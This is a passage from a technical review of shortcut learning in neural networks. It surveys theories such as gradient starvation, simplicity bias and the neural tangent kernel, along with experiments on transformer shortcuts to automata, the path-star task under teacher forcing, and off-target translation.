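Another test by Pezeshki and colleagues, on coloured digits, is weaker evidence for starvation. When the link between colour and label was reversed, ordinary training scored 23.7% and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. However, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so digit shape could predict only 75% of them, while colour predicted about 85%. A learner that simply chose the more predictive feature would also have chosen colour.

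### Where a linear model ends up

The logistic example shows which feature a linear model learns faster, but not which one it relies on in the end. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly approaches the max-margin solution, the weight direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given overall weight size. In the example, the margin is w₂ + 3w₁ when the features agree and w₂ − 3w₁ when they conflict. The smaller of the two is largest when w₁ = 0, so the model eventually relies on the intended feature alone.

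Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed data of this form and showed that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the intended feature's shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Squaring the training time therefore only halves the ratio. The ratio also shrinks more slowly when the shortcut is more predictive. In the logistic example, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at about 1.5, while the intended feature's grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

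The same effect appears in nonlinear networks. One experiment used a dataset with two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that conflicted with it. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, so any extra reliance on the shortcut has to come from the path training takes. Networks trained on the unbalanced data relied on the shortcut more, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

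Adding noise to the inputs can lead even a linear model to rely on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues gave the shortcut a size of 10 and made it correct on 90% of examples. The intended feature had a size of 1 and was always correct, and 298 more coordinates were random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them. On test data where the shortcut was correct only 10% of the time, the model scored under 40%, and its accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

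The max-margin solution relies on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions, because this takes less total weight than using the intended feature. The shortcut feature is so large that a small weight on it handles the 900 or so cases where it agrees with the intended feature. The remaining 100 or so each have their own pattern of noise, which the model can memorise. New conflicting cases have different noise, and the model got only about 30% of them right. Real inputs have plenty of incidental detail to memorise, so this example is probably closer to practice than the two-feature one.

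### Simplicity bias

In the logistic example, the two features are equally simple in form and differ only in size and reliability. Researchers studying simplicity bias examine what happens when one feature needs a more complicated rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature has low values for one class and high values for the other, so one threshold is enough. With a "slab" feature, the classes alternate as the feature's value increases, so the boundary needs several thresholds.

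In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature that was 95% predictive and many seven-slab features that were each 100% predictive. In a seven-slab feature, the class alternates across seven intervals of the feature's value. The networks scored about 95% on held-out data, and shuffling the linear feature between examples reduced their accuracy to 50%, so they were relying on it entirely. They were able to learn the slabs, because the same architectures reached 100% when trained without the linear feature.

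Four image networks showed the same pattern on images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. They relied wholly on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not fix this.

The gradient formula suggests why slab features are at a disadvantage early in training. With three slabs, one class occupies the middle slab and the other occupies the two outer slabs. If examples are equally common in both outer slabs, their contributions to the gradient for a linear weight cancel, so the average gradient is zero when the weights are zero. A network with hidden units can still learn the feature, but it first has to develop units that respond differently to the two sides. Shah and colleagues proved for a three-slab case that a one-hidden-layer network relies almost entirely on the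 linear feature. Their proof uses hinge loss, where an example's contribution to the gradient stays constant until the example reaches a set margin, then drops to zero.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for cross-entropy. In their data, the label depends on whether two bits differ (XOR), and a third bit is a shortcut that usually matches the label. Neither of the first two bits alone correlates with the label. A network with one hidden ReLU layer learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast. Its large margins on examples where the shortcut matches the label then suppress learning of XOR, as in gradient starvation. When the network is trained on an amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label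 and 0% on the rest as the number of input bits grows.

The theorem assumes that the share of conflicting cases shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. When the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR too but keeps the shortcut, with separate groups of units for the two features.

What counts as a feature is less clear outside such artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work lacked a general, rigorous definition, and they give one for networks with a single hidden layer.

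### The neural tangent kernel

Another account drops the fixed list of features and asks which patterns a network learns fastest. The neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. Formally,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters. In extremely wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so a fixed table of its values for all pairs of training examples describes how the network learns.

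This table's eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples, and each has an eigenvalue λ. (Eigenfunctions are the equivalent for a continuous distribution of inputs.) A pattern has a large eigenvalue if it fits examples that reinforce one another. Under squared-error loss, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the model learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

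For a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the inputs. On the data in the logistic example, this kernel gives two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 9.83 and 0.17. The first pattern is mostly the shortcut, and its error shrinks about 56 times as fast as the second's.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts in general are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analyse linear networks on clustered data, where, for example, waterbirds on water form one cluster and waterbirds on land form another. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, and when a shortcut is common, the large clusters are the ones where it agrees with the label.

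They also ask what remains after training finishes. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ is its centre and V is the average variance within clusters. Take an agreeing cluster with 47.5% of the data and a conflicting one with 2.5%, both with centres of length 1. If V is 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. So the imbalance matters much more when examples within a cluster vary a lot.

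To test the idea on real images, Lim and colleagues defined a label's availability as its alignment with the top patterns of a trained network's kernel. On bird and celebrity photographs, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But the researchers constructed the shortcut labels based on which groups of test images the network got wrong, so these labels were bound to resemble what the network had learned. The shortcut labels were also similar to the true labels. For the birds, the network's predictions matched the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82%.

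The availability measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. They made the birds 40% smaller and trained a network from scratch. It first called every bird a landbird, which was right for about 78% of the training images. Later its predictions followed the background, which was right for 95%. Yet the background label had lower availability than the true label throughout, because the true label was closer to the "all landbirds" answer the network had learned first.

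### Where the accounts disagree

Linear networks are the clearest point of apparent conflict. Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to calculate how sensitive a trained network is to rescaling each feature. They proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both, whatever their amplifications. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

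a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the class separation that sets its predictivity. For equally predictive features, the network is therefore more sensitive to the more available one. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time overtakes a 90% core feature once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large.

This formula gives only the direction of the bias. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative. The proof also uses an approximate kernel and assumes very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues object to that last assumption because, by their own formula, cluster size then stops mattering. The two results are compatible because a linear network can be unaffected by amplification and still favour large clusters in noisy data. Linear models are therefore not immune to shortcuts, as Puli and colleagues' experiment also shows.

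The accounts also differ on whether limiting margins should prevent shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues blame the preference for maximum margins. They proved that a model that gives every example the same margin uses only the intended feature in their linear task with more examples than dimensions. Lim and colleagues proved that a linear network approaches the solution for squared-error loss as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, and that this solution can still favour the shortcut when clusters are noisy.

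Limiting margins seems to reduce reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that limit margins, and these raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 71% to between 76% and 81%. Lim and colleagues saw little difference between losses on the same kind of photographs, but they used one fixed penalty and did not report worst-group accuracy for each loss. Large margins are probably one of several reasons training favours the shortcut.

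Simplicity bias cannot predict which feature training will favour when both are linear, as in the logistic example, whereas gradient starvation and the kernel account can. Its main advantage is that it explains why a network does not use a perfectly predictive feature that takes several steps to compute. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity bias describes early training and does not by itself explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof explains this failure in one case, where the large margins left by the simple feature hinder learning of the complex one.

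### Evidence from sequences

Most of this research used vectors or images. Shah and colleagues included a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, but trained it on the same synthetic vectors as the other networks.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran the sequence experiment closest to Hermann and colleagues'. Their term "extractability" corresponds to availability, and "evidence" is the share of training examples that contain the shortcut without the intended feature. They trained a small recurrent network on lists of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the list contained a 2, and the intended feature ranged from "contains a 1" to "the first number equals the last".

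One experiment measured a feature's extractability by the number of bits needed to transmit its labels with the help of a model that learns them along the way, with fewer bits meaning an easier feature. The shortcut took about 370 bits, "contains a 1" took 290, and "first equals last" took nearly 400,000. When the intended feature was "contains a 1", the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples conflicted with the shortcut. When it was "first equals last", the network kept making errors even when a large part of the data conflicted with the shortcut.

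Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and a simpler recurrent model to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Across 20 datasets, with shortcuts such as sentence length or a particular word, extractability and evidence together predicted how far models relied on the shortcut, with statistically significant correlations. This is a little less surprising given that extractability already measures how quickly a model learns the feature on its own. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency in language models trained on rewards instead of correct outputs.

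The other explanations have less evidence from language tasks. Puli and colleagues tested a classifier of toxic online comments, where mentions of certain demographic groups act as a shortcut. Limiting margins raised worst-group accuracy from 60% to between 68% and 70%, which fits their account but does not rule out others. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) extends the idea of simplicity bias to inputs made of discrete tokens and checks its theory on two language tasks, but it only conjectures that simplicity bias is what hurts models trained from scratch.

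| Work | What favours the shortcut | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | High availability | Vectors, images |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Weakening gradients once one feature works | Points in a plane, images |
| Puli and colleagues | Maximum margins, with noise to memorise | Vectors, images, online comments |
| Shah and colleagues | A simpler decision boundary | Vectors, images |
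| LaBonte and Muthukumar | A linear shortcut that suppresses XOR | Vectors of bits |
| Lim and colleagues | Large clusters and large eigenvalues | Points in a plane, images |
| Lovering and colleagues | High extractability, few conflicting cases | Number lists, English sentences |

None of these theories models attention or next-token prediction, which can favour shortcuts of their own. But one translation result looks like an unintended test of availability. Chen and colleagues' model wrote the wrong language far more often when each language had its own tokens in both the encoder and the decoder than when only the decoder had separate tokens. The source language predicted the output language equally well in both cases, but separate encoder tokens made the source language much easier to recognise.

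## Which shortcuts come from the architecture and the training objective?

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If a task takes more steps than there are layers, the model can't carry out the steps one after another before it answers, so it has to use some other rule. The usual training objective causes a separate problem because it gives the model the correct earlier tokens of every answer, which can make the later ones trivial to predict.

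### Doing many steps in a few layers

An automaton has a fixed set of states and reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its new state depends only on its old state and the current symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is symbol number t and δ is the update rule. A recurrent network such as an LSTM works in the same way. It carries an internal state from each token to the next, so it can apply one update rule however long the input is. A transformer instead processes all positions at once. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions up to it, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result.

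*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how a transformer can track an automaton over T symbols with far fewer than T layers. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than T. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, because such a solution can be correct on every input of length T.

A parity automaton's state records whether the number of ones so far is even (0) or odd (1). On the input 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, starting in state 0, it goes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. This takes eight steps, and each depends on the result of the one before.

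A transformer can instead treat each symbol as an instruction, "keep" for 0 and "flip" for 1, and combine neighbouring instructions in pairs:

- Round 1: (flip, keep), (flip, flip), (keep, flip), (keep, flip) become flip, keep, flip, flip.
- Round 2: (flip, keep), (flip, flip) become flip, keep.
- Round 3: (flip, keep) becomes flip.

The combined instruction is to flip, so the final state is 1. Each extra round doubles the length the model can handle, so 100 symbols take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that this method works for every finite-state automaton. For a sequence of T symbols, it needs O(log T) depth and a width that depends on the number of states but not on T.

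A single layer can also compute parity. Attention spread evenly over the eight positions gives the average of the symbols, 5/8, and multiplying by the length gives the count, 5. The feed-forward network then only has to map 5 to "odd". Liu and colleagues showed that a large class of automata have solutions whose depth does not grow with T. These automata break down into counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory cells that an input can reset. For the remaining automata, such as one that tracks arbitrary reorderings of five objects, constant depth is impossible unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which theorists believe to be different, are the same.

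### Where the counting solution breaks

Ordinary training can find such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of their runs scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. Memorisation could not explain that score, because the models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. But training was unstable, and the more complex automata needed more layers.

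The weak point is the step from the count of ones to "odd" or "even". In the paper's construction, the feed-forward network memorises the answer for each count. If a sequence has 100 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of ones is nearly always between 35 and 65, so the training data almost never includes a count of 80. As expected, parity accuracy fell when the share of ones in the test sequences moved away from the 50% used in training, and the model did badly on counts that were rare in training. The evidence that the model counts is indirect, since the researchers did not trace its internal computation. In a model that tracked a walker on a short line of cells, they did find attention heads that locate the last wall the walker hit, as in their proof for that automaton.

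Counting would compute parity correctly at that length if the memorised table were complete, but gaps in the table make it a shortcut in the usual sense.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not restore perfect accuracy, so unfamiliar position markers explain only part of the drop. An LSTM scored perfectly on all of these tests. It also did better when the training data revealed only some of the states.

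A transformer can learn the step-by-step solution too. Liu and colleagues had one write out the state after every symbol and biased its attention towards recent tokens. It then matched the LSTM on parity, both on longer sequences and on sequences with an unusual proportion of ones. This is slower than the counting solution, because the model needs a separate pass for each symbol, while the counting solution handles the whole sequence in one pass.

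### Adding attention to an LSTM

These results leave open whether a transformer counts because it has no recurrent state to use. In the 2025 workshop paper *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested models that have both attention and a recurrent state. The models had to add up a list of digits modulo 10 and were trained on lists of up to 25 digits. Guessing would score about 0.10.

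| Model | Length 25 | Length 30 | Length 35 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| LSTM followed by attention | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention followed by LSTM | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The LSTM alone generalized perfectly, but it lost this ability when attention was added. Attention placed after the LSTM could pass the LSTM's running total through to the output, but training evidently produced a different rule that fitted the short lists equally well.

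Dropping attention is not a good general remedy, because recurrent networks have trouble looking up items from far back. On a harder task from Phan and colleagues, which required both the sum and the value stored under a given key, the LSTM scored only 0.35 at length 25. Their remedy, delayed attention training, switches attention off until the LSTM has learned to keep the running total, then trains both together. With it, the model with attention after the LSTM scored 0.99 at length 50, up from 0.09.

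The delay may work by preventing gradient starvation, in which whichever part fits the data first leaves little gradient for the other, but Phan and colleagues did not test that explanation. Even with the delay, the model's score fell to 0.56 at length 100. They attribute such drops to attention spreading too thinly over long inputs. That is probably only part of the cause here, because a model of the same design trained on lookup alone still scored 0.89 at that length.

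### Teacher forcing

Most language models, like the translation models above, learn to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. When they generate text, they have to continue from their own output.

A common objection to next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as the model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer is entirely right only about 13% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this objection assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well when the preceding tokens are correct. Such a model might still be useful with a procedure that checks its output and backtracks. They designed a task on which teacher forcing fails to produce a model that predicts the next token well even from correct preceding tokens.

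### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length leading from it. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

Suppose the edges are 7→4, 5→8, 3→9, 2→7, 5→2 and 8→3, the start is 5 and the goal is 4. The correct answer is 5, 2, 7, 4. Under teacher forcing, this answer becomes three separate prediction problems (the start node itself is given):

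| Correct tokens shown | Node to predict | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Trace the path back from 4 to 7 to 2, or follow both arms to their ends |
| 5, 2 | 7 | Find the edge that starts at 2 |
| 5, 2, 7 | 4 | Find the edge that starts at 7 |

Only the choice of node 2 depends on the goal. The model can find each of the other nodes by looking up the one edge that leaves the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

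The lookup is simple, so the model learns it early. The later nodes then have almost no loss and contribute almost no gradient. The remaining loss is on the node after the start, and it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, if the model gives each of two arms a probability of one half.

That remaining loss provides little guidance for training. To choose the right arm, the model has to chain several lookups backwards from the goal, and if any one of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. A partly correct procedure therefore doesn't lower the loss, so training can't build on it. If each of four steps had ten candidate operations, the model would have to find the single working combination among 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps, assuming that partly correct combinations are useless. The model ends up memorising the first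 choice for each training graph and guessing on new ones.

They tested this with 200,000 training graphs, whose node labels came from a set of 100. The models were a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention. All three models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs, the models produced the right path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms. This is the accuracy of picking an arm at random. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level result on graphs of several sizes.

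Two further measurements support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put the model on a randomly chosen arm, it followed that arm to the end almost 100% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal. The exception was graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on. The model's accuracy on the first choice alone was about 1/d.

The models failed even on test graphs from the training distribution, with the same number and length of arms, whereas ordinary shortcuts fail only outside that distribution. This happens because the shortcut connects the prompt and part of the correct answer to the next token, rather than connecting the prompt to the answer as an ordinary shortcut does. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited training data would not remove the shortcut, because the lookup works on every example. A held-out test reveals the failure only if the model writes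 the whole path itself. In the example above, a model that guesses the arm and then follows it would get 83% of tokens right under teacher forcing, but 50% of paths right when it generates them itself.

Mamba fails even though it doesn't use attention, so attention is not the cause. A recurrent state kept the LSTM from learning the counting shortcut, but it doesn't help when the training objective reveals most of the answer.

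### Is the cheat really the cause?

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two changes to the training. First, they wrote the path backwards, from goal to start. Each step then only requires looking up the one edge that leads into the current node, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Second, they replaced the correct earlier tokens with uninformative dummies, so the model had to produce the whole path from the prompt alone. This removed the cheat but usually made the task too hard for the model even to fit the training data. On some of the easier graphs, the model did learn the task, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was tracing the path backwards.

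Their conclusion about next-token prediction has drawn several replies. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that a transformer can in principle solve the task and found settings in which models learn it with teacher forcing. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argued that the cheat need not be removed. That work started with a small eight-layer transformer that received freshly generated graphs throughout training. The model still failed on graphs with only nine nodes, so the failure was not due to a shortage of data.

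Small changes to the data then made the task learnable, at least for small graphs. In one change, the prompt names a random node on the correct arm instead of the goal. The first choice then takes one lookup if the named node is 2 in the graph above, two if it is 7, and three if it is 4. Mixing arms of different lengths has a similar effect. Both changes leave the edge lookup as easy as before but give the model simpler versions of the first choice to learn from. Frydenlund concludes that the model fails at the original task because the task lacks these intermediate problems. Randomly hiding some earlier tokens also worked, which fits either explanation because it both blocks the cheat and creates intermediate problems.

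Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one variant, the model first had to list each arm's first node together with its last. This requires following edges but not choosing between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs succeeded.

None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. The results also depend on the setup. With the original data format and a fixed training set, naming a random node worked in only 3 of 20 runs. The experiments still refute the claim that next-token training can't learn this task. They don't show whether similar failures occur in richer tasks such as writing stories. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect they do, but have no experiments on such tasks.

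Another remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer extra outputs for later tokens during training and ignored them after training. On graphs with two arms of five nodes each, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The extra output has to predict the second node on the arm before the model is given the first, so a one-edge lookup is not enough. For a simplified two-layer model on a smaller graph, they proved that this objective trains the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before the goal.

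Huang and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of blocking the cheat from other benefits. They used a binary tree, where the path branches at every step, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The improvement in next-token training seems to suggest that the cheat caused the original failure. However, each branching point in a tree is also a smaller version of the choice at the root, which Frydenlund says the original task lacks, so the experiment can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

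The benefit of multi-token training varies by task. Predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying a set of constraints, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number. Multi-token training is also unreliable on path-star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token models failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that some multi-step methods do worse when trained on the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs than on fresh graphs in every batch.

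Diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of predicting from left to right. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that they can reach nearly 100% on the task, but some training runs stalled, apparently because only backward orders provide a useful signal.

Next-token training does not always prevent a model from looking ahead. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) examined models that write sums starting with the leftmost digit, which can depend on carries from columns they have not yet reached. In models that solved the task, the researchers could read future digits from the internal activations well above chance. Addition may be easier than path-star because it includes intermediate problems. Two random digits in a column add up to something other than 9 in 90% of cases, and then that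 column alone determines whether it passes on a carry.

### Hiding the rest of the working

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, can replace a shallow computation with a sequential one, as the parity scratchpad did. But the written steps can also contain shortcut cues. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a chain-of-thought model copied an inner value that had always matched the final answer in training.

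Their remedy is a recursive model that solves each subproblem in a fresh context. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, it opens a new context for double(2) and gets 4, opens another for square(4) and gets 6, then adds 1 to get 7. Each context returns only its answer, so the working inside one subproblem can't influence another. Yang and colleagues proved that an ordinary chain-of-thought transformer could imitate this behaviour with a constant number of extra layers. Any difference in results should therefore come from what the model learns rather than what it can represent.

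They trained both kinds of model on the same expressions, limiting the full written-out working to 595 tokens. On held-out expressions within that limit, both were nearly perfect. On longer ones, they differed greatly:

| Length of working, relative to the limit | Recursive model (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
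| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

With each of the six planted cues, the recursive model scored 86.0% to 99.7% after the cue stopped matching the answer, while chain of thought scored 0.3% to 14.7%. This comparison favours recursion by design, because the researchers chose cues that the recursive model had no access to. It would still have access to a cue inside a subproblem.

The method also requires training data that already divides each problem into suitable parts, which is easy to supply for nested arithmetic and harder for most language tasks. The theoretical guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. The drop in the last row is consistent with this limit, since some subproblems there were longer than any the model had seen.

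### Longer reasoning during training

Training can also favour step-by-step computation without prescribing the steps. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning a model could do during training while checking only its final answers. With more reasoning, out-of-distribution accuracy kept improving even after accuracy on familiar data had stopped rising.

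The first experiments used looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The model had to start at the last symbol of a sequence, find the previous occurrence of that symbol, move to the position after it, and repeat this four times. In the training sequences, the positions visited added up to an even number, and in the out-of-distribution test they added up to an odd number. Two loops were enough for nearly 100% accuracy on even totals, but accuracy on odd totals kept rising until about 44 loops.

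A toy case suggests why repetition can help. Suppose the intended rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, and the training data leaves out the last of these. A learner that can pick any function may send 2 anywhere. Now suppose the rule has to be some function applied four times:

- It can't send 2 to 2. Then 1 and 2 would both end at 2, but after two or more applications on three elements, everything is on a cycle, where different elements stay different.
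- It can't send 2 to 1. Then 1 and 2 would swap, but four applications of a swap put both back where they started.

Only the correct answer, 0, is left. With three repetitions, however, the only function that fits the training data is the wrong one, which swaps 1 and 2. Xue and colleagues proved that, for this kind of task, most large numbers of repetitions leave only the correct rule if the number of elements is chosen suitably.

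They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on polynomial equations, rewarding correct answers. Limiting answers to 256 tokens during training gave the best accuracy on new polynomial problems. On mixed arithmetic, which was not in the training data, accuracy kept rising as the limit increased, up to the largest limit of 4,096 tokens. This held even when every model could write 4,096 tokens at test time, so the difference came from the training limit. With limits of 128 and 256, rewards began to rise just as the answers abruptly became shorter, and the models ended up answering with little working. With a limit of 4,096, the answers grew longer throughout training.

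The language-model result comes from one small model and one pair of topics. The theory also holds only if repetition rules out the shortcut, as in the toy case, or training penalises the shortcut more heavily than the intended computation. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-looking shortcut could survive both the repetition and the penalty, in which case longer reasoning might not help.

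## When in training does the shortcut take hold?

Features that are easy to extract get the largest gradients at the start of training. A shortcut should therefore appear early, and the intended rule later, if the model learns it at all. Experiments on reading comprehension and images mostly fit this order. Translation models trained from scratch seem to do the reverse, writing in the requested language early in training and drifting into English later.

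### Easy rules first

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer a question by picking a phrase from a passage. If the passage contains only one date, a model can answer any "when" question by choosing that date. To isolate this shortcut, they made two versions of each passage. The hard version mentions several dates or names of the right kind, so the model has to recognise which sentence the question paraphrases. For the easy version, they deleted the sentences containing the competing dates or names.

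They then fine-tuned BERT on each version separately. BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions (F1 here measures word overlap with the correct answer) after 250 steps on the easy version and 350 on the hard one. When they let only some of BERT's final hidden units contribute to the answer, 96 units were enough for 91% on the easy questions, while the hard ones needed 384.

This shows that the shortcut is easier to learn, but not that a model trained on both versions learns it first. Lai and colleagues also mixed the two versions in different proportions. As the share of easy questions rose from 0% to 90%, the F1 of BiDAF, an older reading model, fell from 69% to 55% on hard test questions. They conclude that learning the shortcut early hinders learning the harder skill later. But the number of hard training questions also fell by 90%, which may explain some of the drop.

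In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with red or green colouring as the shortcut. The network quickly learned to use colour, and digit shape became dominant only later in the same training run. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards colour, although the noise carried no information about the class.

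Like the kernel account, their theory predicts that a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. It also suggests why noise favours colour. Suppose a feature adds a pattern of strength β to the table of similarities between inputs, and noise adds a random pattern of strength σ. In a large dataset, the squared overlap between the feature's pattern and the nearest pattern in the noisy table is about 1 − σ²/β² if β is larger than σ, and close to zero otherwise. The squared overlap is therefore about 0.89 for a feature three times as strong as the noise, but only 0.31 for one 1.2 times as strong. Noise obscures the weaker feature more, and here that is probably shape.

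Transformers also learn the easy parts of a task first. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks where the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. In one task, the model reads 16 numbers and writes 16 more. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17. During the plateau, the model got the first output right and most of the others wrong. In multi-digit addition, the model learned the leading digit first, which is just the final carry.

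These partial solutions still give wrong answers on the training data, so they are not shortcuts, and the loss keeps pushing the model to improve. During the plateau, the model's attention was already shifting gradually towards the right inputs. Multiplying the attention on those inputs by ten from the start made the model learn the task sooner.

The models also repeated themselves during the plateau. After roughly 50 training steps on the 16-number task, about 80% of outputs were the same as the next one. Gopalani and Hu found similar behaviour in Pythia, a family of open language models, which often produced a single repeated token, such as a line break, early in pretraining. This repetition affects how the translation results should be interpreted.

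### Learning curves for translation

Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked their English-centric model of six languages over 100,000 training steps. On the directions in the training data, the off-target ratio fell to almost zero by step 400 and stayed there. On the zero-shot directions, it fell to 20.1% at step 600, then rose, fluctuated after step 20,000, and ended at about 36%. Translation quality improved throughout training on the trained directions but fluctuated on the zero-shot ones. The same pattern appeared when Romanian replaced English as the centric language.

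They conclude that the shortcut takes hold late in training, though it appears within the first 1,000 steps when training starts from a pretrained model. The next table uses their sample translations to show what the model could do at each stage. The model had to translate a French sentence about a good opportunity to see the northern lights into English, a trained direction, and into Chinese, a zero-shot one.

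| Step | French to English | French to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | "The the the the the the." | "of the the the the the." |
| 600 | "It is the world of the world, the world's the world's the world." | One Chinese character, repeated |
| 10,000 | A mostly correct translation | A Chinese opening, then English |
| 50,000 | A good translation | A good translation in Chinese |
| 100,000 | A good translation | A good translation, but in English |

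### What "late" means

The low off-target ratio at step 600 is weak evidence that the model had learned the intended rule, because the model could not yet translate, even into English. A language detector can count a string of repeated Chinese characters as Chinese, so nonsense in the right script can lower the ratio.

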